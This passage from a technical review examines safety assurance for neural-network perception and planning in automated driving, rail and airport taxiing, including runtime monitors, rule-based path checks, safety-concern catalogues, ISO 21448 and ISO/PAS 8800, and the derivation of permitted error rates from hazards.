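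The rule missed two failures in which the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. It applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the misclassification also kept the check from running. Yang and Wang regard this as a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. Checking this rule requires knowing which objects are real pedestrians. That information is available in a simulator, but on the road it would have to come from an independent source such as a second sensor.

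The 93.5% detection rate also warrants some caution because Yang and Wang counted failures by the same rule that the monitor enforces, which makes a high rate likely. There were also only 31 failures, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 79% and 99%.

### Checking the planned path

An alternative is to ignore the source of the error and check what the car is about to do. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, did this at the self-driving division of Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet. Their planner is a neural network that learned from 300 hours of human driving. It receives a list of nearby road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and proposes a path for the next few seconds. A layer of hand-written rules then examines the path:

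- The car must be physically able to follow it, within limits on acceleration, curvature and similar quantities.
- It must be legal, so the car may not run a red light or a stop sign, ignore the right of way, or leave the road.
- It must not come too close to the predicted position of anyone else.

If the path fails any check, the software generates simple alternatives, such as keeping the current speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and chooses the remaining one closest to the network's original proposal.

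Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with and without the rules, using recorded traffic from Palo Alto and San Francisco. The figures are events per 1,000 miles.

| | Network alone | With the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Driving much more slowly than the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

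The rules made the car more hesitant, much as false alarms do in selective prediction. But they also worked for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which were far worse on their own. Because the rules ignore the causes of mistakes, the same few checks caught both those the network made by cutting corners and those it made by treating a bus as if it were the size of a car.

The rate is still about one collision every 217 miles. Vitelli and colleagues also drove a real car for more than 150 miles through San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the rules controlled it 7.9% of the time. That distance is too short to estimate the collision rate. They describe one kind of failure that the rules did not prevent in simulation, in which the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

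The 95% applies to errors in planning. The network and the rules both depend on the car's perception system to detect other road users, although only the rules also receive predictions of where those road users will go. The simulated traffic came from recordings of what that system had detected. A person whom the cameras missed during recording would be absent from the simulation, so the car could not hit them there. On a real street, if the detector misses the man in the dark coat, the planner may propose a path through him, and the rules will not block it.

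## Catalogues of safety concerns for driving and rail perception

A manufacturer that wants to use a learned component on roads or railways needs an assurance case, a written argument that the system is safe enough, with the supporting evidence and assumptions. Engineers at Bosch, a German supplier to the car industry, listed the properties of deep learning that could undermine such an argument and called them safety concerns.

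### Nine concerns and ten mitigations

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) provides the first list, which pairs nine safety concerns about networks that perceive a vehicle's surroundings with ten approaches to mitigation. The paper defines a safety concern as an underlying issue that may harm a system's safety. Some concerns lead directly to what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency, while others make a network so opaque that engineers struggle to assess it.

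| Concern | Mitigation approaches |
|---|---|
| Development data represent the real world poorly | Justified data collection, reliable confidence values, testing, analysis of test results, labelling guidelines |
| The world changes over time | Reliable confidence values, continual updates |
| People cannot understand the network's behaviour | Methods that make the network partly interpretable |
| Behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown | Justified data collection, reliable confidence values, testing, analysis of test results, continual updates |
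| Confidence values are unreliable | Reliable confidence values, partly interpretable networks, testing |
| Small input changes can alter the answer (brittleness) | Reliable confidence values, defences against specified attacks, testing, analysis of test results, continual updates |
| Test data are not separate enough from training data | Rules for dividing the data |
| Results depend on label quality | Labelling guidelines |
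| Metrics ignore safety | Metrics that reflect safety |

The catalogue lists reliable confidence values as a mitigation for five of the nine concerns, although better calibration does not necessarily reveal more of a network's errors. The last three concerns have one mitigation each, which mostly restates the concern as an instruction.

Willers and colleagues advise developers to state what an attacker could do before choosing a defence against attacks. Changing pixels inside a car's computer requires access to that car, so they consider this threat probably negligible. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign without such access, and the sticker can affect every car that passes.

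They also concede that nobody knows when a concern is sufficiently mitigated. Many of the methods produce a score, but engineers often cannot determine what score a network needs to be safe.

### Fourteen concerns in four categories

After discussions with safety experts, another Bosch team, which shared two members with the first, revised the list in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). They kept six of the nine concerns unchanged, split the one about unrepresentative data into four, broadened those about confidence and metrics, and added two. They grouped the resulting fourteen by source, partly so that a company can assign each concern to the right team.

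| Category | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of that domain; distributional shift over time |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle; insufficient labelling quality; susceptibility to data biases; domain mismatch |
| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process; uncertainty quantification challenges; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
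| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; safety-agnostic performance evaluation; unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail |

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. The first and last categories apply to any component for automated driving, and the middle two are specific to deep learning.

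**Distributional shift over time.** Many driving datasets contain no electric scooters because the datasets' creators did not foresee them. A detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, and the planning software might then predict walking pace for someone moving several times faster. Seasons, fashions and ageing sensors can also change the network's input. Developers therefore have to keep watching for new conditions after the car goes on sale.

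**Leakage in the development cycle.** Leakage means that the test data are not independent of the data used in development. Driving data are prone to it because cameras record sequences of nearly identical frames. Suppose that 40% of a detector's test pictures have a near twin in the training set. The detector errs on 0.5% of those and on 5% of the others, so its measured error is

$$0.4 \times 0.5\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 3.2\%$$

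The error will be 5% on new streets. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, reduces the risk of leakage by keeping all pictures from any one city in the same set. Leakage can also happen without duplicates if developers test many versions of a network on the same pictures and keep the best, because they gradually fit their choices to those pictures.

**Idiosyncrasies of the model building process.** Developers make many choices in training that can have unexpected effects. A standard loss function, cross-entropy, is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If $p$ is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3 whether the network mistakes a person for road or a bus for a truck. The first mistake is far more dangerous, because the car might drive into the person but would presumably brake for either vehicle. Developers can give the first mistake more weight, but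 emphasising rare critical cases may worsen results on common ones. Abrecht and colleagues therefore want evidence about the side effects of each decision.

**Safety-agnostic performance evaluation.** A metric that counts every miss equally can make a detector look less safe than it is. In an example from the 2020 list, a car travelling at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would need a minute to reach that person, yet the metric counts the error as heavily as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car. A detector can also look safer than it is if the test set consists mostly of large, fully visible people. Better metrics would weight each object by its relevance to the driving task.

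### Problem space and solution space

Abrecht and colleagues call the concerns the problem space and the mitigations the solution space. They concentrate on the concerns, partly because any team that builds perception for automated driving faces much the same ones, whereas a mitigation designed for one system usually has to be changed before it suits another.

Their other reason is that the same wrong output can need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because someone attached an adversarial patch to it, or because the sign has a design absent from the training data. Training against attacks might help in the first case but probably not in the second, which needs new training images or a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. One remedy can also address several concerns. Combining sensors helps counter attacks on a single network, reduce flicker in detections from frame to frame, and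 estimate uncertainty. Abrecht and colleagues contrast their approach with a general list of machine learning safety problems by Hendrycks and others, which places robustness, a problem, beside monitoring, a remedy.

The separation is useful but incomplete. "Uncertainty quantification challenges" refers to a difficulty in applying a remedy. A poor uncertainty estimate prevents the rest of the system from detecting that the network has missed a pedestrian, but it does not cause the miss. Willers and colleagues had acknowledged that confidence values may not help with the perception task itself, and valued them for supporting a safety argument.

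### From a concern to a verifiable requirement

Neither Bosch list specifies what evidence would settle a concern. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a procedure for this. Most of them work at Siemens, which builds trains, and their procedure has four steps:

1. Experts in safety, AI and the application choose the concerns that are relevant to the system.
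2. They break each concern down into goals specific enough to assess.
3. For each goal they write one or more verifiable requirements, which the evidence must show to be either met or not met.
4. Developers apply the chosen metrics at the appropriate stage of the system's life, correct any deficiency, and measure again until the system meets the requirement.

The case study is a driverless regional train from safe.trAIn, a German research project. It covers only three concerns and one component, a network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The main measure of performance is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks as track.

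| Concern | Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | The process follows quality guidelines, and labelling staff pass a test on them |
| | Checked labels with a known effect | An inspector reviews more than *x*% of labels. Networks trained on accurate and on inaccurate labels differ in performance by no more than a set limit |
| | Automatic detection of wrong labels | Staff correct or remove every image that the detection method flags |
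| Problems with synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The difference is no more than a set limit |
| | Similar processing of both | The network's internal values have sufficiently similar distributions |
| Lack of robustness | Deliberate attacks are irrelevant | Experts approve a written argument for this |
| | Resistance to known disturbances | Performance reaches a set minimum in each condition |
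| | No unknown weaknesses | Performance reaches a set minimum on images from a search for new problems |

Developers need synthetic images because railway accidents are too rare to supply enough real ones. The requirement for similar performance is

$$|P(D_{\text{real}}) - P(D_{\text{synth}})| \le \epsilon$$

where $P$ is the network's performance on a set of images and $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference. A network that performs equally badly on both sets would satisfy this. The robustness requirement avoids the problem by setting a minimum $v_i$ for every condition $i$, such as dust on the lens or bad weather:

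$$P(D_i) \ge v_i \quad \text{for all } i$$

But the images for these tests come from altering real photographs, so this evidence depends on showing that altered images are realistic enough.

In its risk analysis, the project team judged the chance of an attack on the train negligible, so it needed only a written argument instead of tests. A carmaker probably could not make the same argument about attacks that use stickers on road signs.

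Schnitzer and colleagues claim that the case study demonstrates the method's "practicality and effectiveness". It shows how to turn three broad concerns into ten requirements, but it reports no measurements of a network. It also gives no values for $x$, $\epsilon$ and $v_i$, so the question of thresholds that Willers and colleagues raised is still open. Schnitzer and colleagues accept that their metrics may not be sufficient evidence, and that addressing the concerns does not estimate how likely the train is to cause harm.

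### Measuring weaknesses in pedestrian detection

Other work in the safe.trAIn project did produce quantitative results. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of people on whom a network performs much worse than average. They did not start from the Bosch lists, but their method can be used to measure susceptibility to data biases.

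They cut each pedestrian out of the test images and discarded the smallest cut-outs, which are hard to label. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, then labelled each remaining cut-out for blur and for the person's apparent age, gender, skin colour and clothing colour. Finally, a search program examined every group defined by one or two of these attributes and ranked the groups by error and size.

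CLIP makes mistakes, which usually blur the differences between groups. The team estimated how often its labels were right by checking 60 samples for each attribute, and then corrected the error rates:

$$e = \frac{e_{+}\,p_{-} - e_{-}\,(1-p_{+})}{p_{+}+p_{-}-1}$$

Here $e_+$ is the network's error on people whom CLIP labels as having an attribute, and $e_-$ is its error on the others. The shares of these labels that are right are $p_+$ and $p_-$. Suppose that a detector really misses 20% of people in dark clothes and 5% of the rest, and that CLIP's labels are right 80% of the time for "dark" and 90% for "bright". The observed errors will be 17% and 6.5%, and the formula recovers the true figure for dark clothes:

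$$\frac{0.17 \times 0.9 - 0.065 \times 0.2}{0.8+0.9-1} = 20\%$$

The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to CLIP's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. Deep shadow, for example, could easily mislead both.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on 202,599 celebrity photographs that already had attribute labels. An image classifier failed to recognise a person in about 5.6% of them, and the groups with the highest error rates all wore hats. For women in hats, the true error was 69%, the uncorrected estimate 38% and the corrected estimate 61%. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true error of 51%. They argue that overestimating an error is better for safety than underestimating it.

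They then examined two road models and one rail model. The table gives the highest-ranked weak group for each, and the average errors are derived from their published figures.

| Test images | Average error | Weakest group | Corrected error | Accuracy of a key label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (road) | 5.7% | Partly hidden people in sharp pictures (319) | 22.1% | "Not blurry": 48% |
| Cityscapes (road) | 1.5% | Adults with dark skin (690) | 10.5% | "Dark skin": 55% |
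| RailSem19 (rail) | 64.4% | Young people (541) | 86.6% | "Young": 42% |

These differences are large, but the last column is a reason for caution, because the weakest group in each dataset depends on the label that CLIP got wrong most often. The correction divides by $p_+ + p_- - 1$, which is only 0.19 for blurriness in BDD100K, so it magnifies the observed difference about five times, along with any error in the estimates from 60 samples. It would also be odd if a detector missed people more often in sharp pictures than in blurry ones.

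The rail results have the same problem. The error for young people with dark skin is given as exactly 100%, but the reported gap from the average implies about 110%, so the software probably capped an impossible value. The results are therefore more useful for choosing which pictures to collect and check next than for measuring error rates. The search also covers only the attributes that someone thought to list.

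### Errors in the evidence

The 2022 survey by Mohseni and colleagues has three types of prediction error, and only some of the fourteen concerns fit them.

| Concern | Error type in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|
| Distributional shift over time, domain mismatch | Distributional |
| Insufficient coverage, data biases | Generalization if the cases are as rare in use as in training, distributional if they are more common in use |
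| Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | Generalization |
| Brittleness | Adversarial if someone altered the input on purpose, distributional if unfamiliar weather did, generalization if detections flicker in ordinary video |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Generalization for training labels, none for test labels |
| Limited specifiability, misalignment of intention, specification and implementation, uncertainty quantification, incomprehensibility | None, although the survey lists related remedies |
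| Leakage, safety-agnostic evaluation, unknown predictions for rare cases | None |

The last row and the wrong test labels are errors in the evidence about a model. If engineers correct a test label or choose a better metric, they understand the network better, but its output for each image stays the same. Mohseni and colleagues mention weak test sets but have no category for them.

Without such a category, people can misclassify the results. As before, $R_S$ and $R_T$ are a model's true errors on the training distribution and in use. If $\hat{R}_S$ is the error measured in testing, the gap that a company sees between testing and use has two parts:

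$$R_T - \hat{R}_S = (R_T - R_S) + (R_S - \hat{R}_S)$$

The first part is distributional error and the second is the mistake in the evaluation. In the leakage example, if the new streets resemble those in the training data, the distributional error is zero and the whole 1.8-point gap comes from the flawed test. A company that blamed the gap on a change in driving conditions might collect pictures in new places without fixing the test set.

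These errors can contribute to an accident without causing any wrong prediction, because they can lead a company to release a detector it would otherwise have held back. An investigator who classifies only the failure to detect a pedestrian may never ask why the detector passed its tests.

That question does come up in the Bosch lists, although their definitions don't fit it well. Abrecht and colleagues define a concern as a source of a functional insufficiency in the network, but a bad metric can hide the network's weaknesses without changing the network.

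### Overlap, severity and completeness

The fourteen concerns overlap. If a detector fails to recognise a scooter rider, one engineer might attribute the failure to a change in the world, another to insufficient coverage, and a third to the long tail of rare cases. Abrecht and colleagues do not consider the overlap a problem, because mitigating the overlapping part helps with every concern involved. They keep distributional shift over time separate from domain mismatch because developers can control which cameras and data they use but not how the world changes.

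Overlap between concerns is reasonable for a team looking for remedies, but less suitable for accident statistics, because different people could record the same failure under different headings. It can also make an assurance case look stronger than it is if the same test result appears as evidence under three concerns.

The lists do not rank concerns by severity either, so a team with limited time cannot tell whether to begin with labels or with brittleness. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) tried to rate a shorter list of five limitations: lack of generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They used two standard procedures from the car industry, one for safety and one for security. For safety, they considered how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether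 a driver could control it. For security, they considered the impact and feasibility of an attack.

In their security assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues rated every threat they linked to generalization or robustness as high risk. They rated threats linked to explainability and plausibility as medium, and those linked to efficiency as medium or low. The order differed for safety. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, had a relatively low safety impact but posed a greater security risk, because an attacker could provoke them. They state that the ratings reflect their own judgement rather than incident data or the views of a wider group of experts.

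The severity of a concern depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, so more data would not produce one fixed ranking. A company would have to rank the concerns again for each system, which weakens the case for reusing one catalogue across projects.

No one can show that a catalogue is complete, either. The Bosch list grew from nine entries to fourteen in about four years, and two of the additions were entirely new. The shorter list of five includes efficiency, because a correct detection that arrives too late is useless to the planner. Abrecht and colleagues treat slow responses as a property to test under evaluation, not as a separate concern. They also limit their list to perception networks trained with supervised learning, and warn that systems that learn the whole path from camera to steering raise further challenges.

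Schnitzer and colleagues advise developers to start with a published list, remove what does not apply and add any concern they discover. An assurance case built this way can show that developers dealt with the concerns they knew about. ISO 21448 also requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and a list of known concerns cannot show this.

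## Functional insufficiencies in the automotive safety standards

Engineers at Bosch and Siemens started from the neural network and listed properties that could undermine its safety. ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, describes how a weakness in a vehicle leads to an accident. The weakness is called a functional insufficiency, and it is either a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. It can remain in a vehicle for years without effect until a circumstance in the driving scene, called a triggering condition, activates it. The vehicle then behaves hazardously, which may cause harm depending on the surrounding traffic.

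Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, illustrate the chain with a cruise control system whose radar covers too little of the road on bends. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality".) A slower car ahead on a bend is the triggering condition. The radar detects it late, so the system brakes late and the cars collide, although every part worked as built.

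The chain in ISO 21448 resembles the chain of fault, error and failure described by Avižienis and colleagues, with the insufficiency as a dormant fault and the triggering condition as its activation. Their chain ends when a system delivers the wrong service. The ISO 21448 chain also includes the surrounding traffic, because whether late braking hurts anyone depends on how close other cars are.

### Gaps in the specification and limits of performance

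A specification insufficiency is an incomplete specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Conrad and Schildbach's examples include a system that follows the car in front too closely because nobody fully specified the following distance, and a motorway pilot that cannot handle unusual road signs because its specification omitted them. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a short radar range, a slow computer or weak steering actuators.

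Tests against written requirements can reveal performance insufficiencies but not gaps in the specification, since a component with such a gap may still meet every written requirement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives potholes as an example. Under ISO 26262, engineers consider potholes only if the system definition includes a requirement about them, such as slowing down on bad surfaces. Without such a requirement, driving fast over a pothole does not count as a malfunction.

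Performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification are harder to separate in a learned component. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) links biased or incomplete training data to performance insufficiencies, but training data also take the place of a specification. If a detector misses people at night because its training set has few night pictures, one engineer could classify this as a performance insufficiency and another as a gap in the data specification.

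### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios, by whether they are hazardous for a given system and whether its developers know about them. Patel and colleagues number the four areas as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers aim to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. If they then change the design so that the car handles the scenario safely, it moves to Area 1. They can also exclude the scenario from the operational design domain.

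Which area a scenario belongs to depends partly on what the developers know, so the same scenario may be in Area 2 for one company and Area 3 for another. Nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3, but driving tests can put an upper bound on how often they occur. If a car drives 1,000 representative hours without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such scenarios is about three per 1,000 hours. A large fleet could still meet many of them at a rate below that bound.

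### A trajectory planner for the motorway

Conrad and Schildbach applied the standard to a planner for German motorways that calculates a car's path and speed for the next six seconds. The planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds, it predicts the car's motion in 120 steps and searches for the steering and drive commands that best balance progress, a central position in the lane, distance from obstacles and smooth control. Hard limits rule out collisions.

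This planner's insufficiencies come from choices that engineers made explicitly, because it is not a learned component. Conrad and Schildbach assumed that the planner receives an accurate map and reliable predictions of other road users. The hazards they considered were leaving the assigned lane and colliding with a vehicle or obstacle.

They used several methods that ISO 21448 recommends, including examining the operational design domain, the system's architecture and extreme values of its parameters. They identified 14 insufficiencies and 40 triggering conditions. The table lists some of them.

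| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam in which drivers must clear a path for ambulances | The planner cannot form such a path | A new driving mode, with a requirement that the rest of the system detect the jam |
| Blocked road just beyond the six-second horizon | The car cannot stop within the horizon | A lower maximum speed |
| Wild boar running onto the road | The planner finds no safe path, or finds one too late | Use only on roads with a game fence, a defensive driving mode, a backup planner and more computing time |
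| Gust of wind on a bridge | The planner and the steering controller may set up oscillations | The planner keeps the first four steps of its previous path |
| Two lanes merge and the right of way is unclear | The car drives too cautiously or never moves | A planner that models how other drivers react, which is still a research topic |
| None known | The solver finds no path although one may exist | Logic that switches to the backup planner or an emergency operation |

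The second row gives a simple formula. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ can stop within the horizon only if its speed is no higher than

$$v_{\max} = N_p \, t_s \, a$$

where $N_p$ is the number of steps and $t_s$ is the length of each, so $N_p t_s$ is six seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road permits about 173 km/h. The original domain included roads so slippery that their friction coefficient was only 0.15, which limits braking to about 1.5 metres per second squared and the speed to about 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach therefore proposed a higher minimum friction, and they raised the minimum temperature from −20°C to 4°C to exclude snow and ice.

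The short horizon could be either kind of insufficiency. Someone specified six seconds, so specifying a longer horizon would remove the problem. But a longer horizon also needs more computing time and predictions of traffic further ahead, and the system's performance limits both. Conrad and Schildbach explain the two kinds but do not assign each of their 14 entries to one.

Remedies can also conflict. Keeping four steps of the old path prevents oscillations but delays the planner's reaction by 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about seven metres. Conrad and Schildbach accept the delay because human drivers typically need 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react, but it still leaves the car less room to avoid the boar.

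The links between the columns are many to many. An obstacle that appears suddenly can activate three insufficiencies: the planner may find no collision-free path, run out of time, or choose a dangerous manoeuvre. A wrong-way driver or a car reversing in a traffic jam can also activate the first. An engineer who finds one triggering condition for an insufficiency therefore has reason to look for others.

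Conrad and Schildbach derived their list by analysis and brainstorming, and call for simulations to confirm many of the entries. They plan to simulate extreme values only in pairs, such as the strongest permitted side wind on the steepest permitted bank, because testing every combination would take too long. The simulations could miss a hazard that needs three extremes at once. The list also gives no frequencies, so readers cannot tell from it whether wild boar or merging lanes deserve more attention.

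### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the two older standards to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers risks from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. The last two are malfunctions. For example, a programming mistake that swaps two colour channels would be a systematic error. An output insufficiency occurs when nothing is broken but the AI element still performs inadequately, as when a detector misses a man in a dark coat.

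Engineers address malfunctions by adapting ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. ISO proposes a causal model of functional insufficiencies, which developers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. The clause on errors describes a chain of cause and effect, classifies root causes, and separately classifies errors by their safety impact. This separates causes from consequences, much as Avižienis and colleagues did.

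Pavlitska and colleagues report that the document also lists safety-related properties of a model, including robustness, generalization capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. They found this list too broad for their study of driving perception and used a shorter one.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which concerns functions that need awareness of the surroundings. Unlike ISO 21448, it covers engine control units that use AI to optimise their performance, and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, such as a learned monitor that checks another network. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

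ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for every product because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The document instead sets out principles for the assurance argument that each project team must build. It does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which remains the task of the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

The document is an ISO Publicly Available Specification, which requires a lower level of agreement than a full International Standard. ISO has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026, and the first edition was still the published one in June 2026.

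### Breaking down a vehicle-level target

A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 needs to know how well the AI component must perform. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the methods behind a BMW system for motorway traffic jams, objects that the specification takes this as given. The specification assumes that engineers have already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates or similar targets and assigned the relevant ones to the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests such a division for highly automated cars but is vague about how to do it.

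The problem of functional insufficiencies depends on the level of automation. At SAE Levels 0 to 2, the driver supervises the system at all times. A simple limiter can prevent a lane-keeping system from steering violently, and the driver can correct its smaller mistakes. A company might therefore accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, a rate it can check through test driving. At Level 3, the driver may look away, so the perception system must meet far stricter targets that would take too long to check through test driving alone.

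The BMW framework instead tests the parts and calculates the performance of the whole. In its simplified example, three different types of sensor watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After an allowance for the uncertainty of such small counts, their estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is

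$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

The company would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system. Testing the parts reduces that number by a factor of 100.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy spray makes two sensors fail together in one encounter out of 10,000. The system's failure probability rises about tenfold, to $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, yet a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such case. Engineers therefore need to know what could make sensors fail together before they can trust the calculation.

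### Rating the limitations of neural networks

In a 2026 risk assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues tried to connect model error to vehicle hazards by starting from their five limitations of neural networks. They named a hazard for each limitation and rated it with the ISO 26262 method, which grades severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (hard or impossible to control).

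The ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough. S3, E4 and C3 give the highest level, D. If drivers could usually regain control, the controllability rating would be C2 and the level would fall to C.

For lack of generalization, the hazard is a collision after the network fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions, and Pavlitska and colleagues consider a fatal injury possible. Their controllability ratings for the other four limitations are as follows:

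| Limitation | Hazard | Controllability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | A slow response prevents timely braking or steering | C3 | The driver cannot intervene in time |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot find failure modes that appear in use | C3 | The driver does not know about the malfunction |
| Plausibility | A false obstacle or similar output causes a wrong manoeuvre | C2 | The driver may regain control |
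| Robustness | An attack causes a crash or a missed detection | C3 | Cars at Level 4 and above have no driver to fall back on |

Pavlitska and colleagues assume different kinds of car in the last two rows, which partly explains the lower rating for plausibility. At Level 4, no driver is ready to correct an implausible output either, so plausibility should also be C3 there, and its safety level could rise by one step.

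Rating a network's limitations also departs from the method's usual purpose, which is to rate a hazard in a particular driving situation. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian does the same harm whether the network generalized badly or responded too slowly. Exposure measures how often the situation arises, not how often the network makes the mistake, so two detectors, one wrong in 1% of cases and the other in 20%, could receive identical ratings. The assessment can help a company decide which hazards need strict safety goals, but the company needs another method to set a limit on the error rate.

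### From a hazard to a permitted error rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, worked in the opposite direction, from a hazard to the number of mistakes a network may make. His example is an emergency braking system for aircraft moving on the ground. A neural network detects "No Entry" signs in camera images, and the system alerts the crew. Pai left automatic braking out of the analysis, so the pilot's lookout remains the main protection.

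The derivation has four steps.

**Severity.** Aviation engineers rate a malfunction of the alert as minor, which permits a probability of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

A fault tree places an unwanted event at the top and the combinations of failures that could cause it below. Here the alert can malfunction because of the warning display, the braking controller, other hardware or the sign detector. The detector's share of the permitted probability is $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. Adjusting for an average of two signs per flight and a four-hour flight time gives a target of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

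**Rule for confirming a sign.** The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If each image has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

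The probability that the system misses a sign equals the target limit of one in 5,000 when the network's probability $p$ of missing the sign in a single image is about 0.124. Pai chose a stricter limit of 0.1 for $p$, which allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten. At that limit, the formula gives a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ that the system misses the sign, a quarter of the target.

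An earlier analysis of the same braking system permitted a miss rate of 0.19 and required only 5 detections out of 12. Under Pai's formula, that combination gives a failure probability of about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, twice the target.

The number of images the network can use to detect a sign depends on the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The network must detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. At half the speed, the network would have 7.4 seconds, enough for about six times as many images. A lower speed limit could therefore make a weaker network acceptable.

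Pai also calculated that developers need at least 26,393 independent test images to support the requirement. A test set of that size keeps the measured error within 0.012 of the true error with 99.9% confidence.

The independence assumption is weak because the 12 consecutive images show the same sign in the same light. Suppose a network misses signs in 5% of daytime images and 20% of night images, and a third of taxi operations take place at night. Its average miss rate is then exactly the permitted 10%. But the formula gives a failure probability of about $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ at night, so the average over day and night is about $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$, more than six times the target.

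Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that the formula only sets the requirements, which engineers must verify with realistic sequences of images. Such a test could expose the problem in the example, provided they also check the target for the whole operation. However, to demonstrate fewer than one missed sign in 5,000 at 95% confidence, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a failure, which removes much of the advantage of deriving a requirement for single images.

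The analysis also leaves out false alarms and does not consider other signs that the network could mistake for "No Entry". Pai says that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements more lenient than they should be.

### What a hazard analysis needs from a list of error types

An analysis that starts from hazards can find dangers that involve no wrong prediction. The planner that cannot make way for an ambulance receives correct information about the traffic jam, so none of the three error types in the 2022 survey applies. The same analysis can show that a 10% miss rate is tolerable, which nobody could determine from the cause of the misses.

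But a fault tree needs a probability for each failure at the bottom, and that probability holds only under certain conditions. In the day-and-night example, the network's average error met the requirement, but the system still failed too often. Engineers would discover this only if they thought to measure the error at night separately. The survey's roots of distributional error, such as changes in lighting or in the frequency of each class, can help engineers choose which conditions to separate and identify triggering conditions that a brainstorming session about motorways might miss.

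Pai proposes a step in this direction. He would divide the network's permitted error into two parts:

$$R_p(f) = R_p^{(r)}(f) + R_p^{(g)}(f)$$

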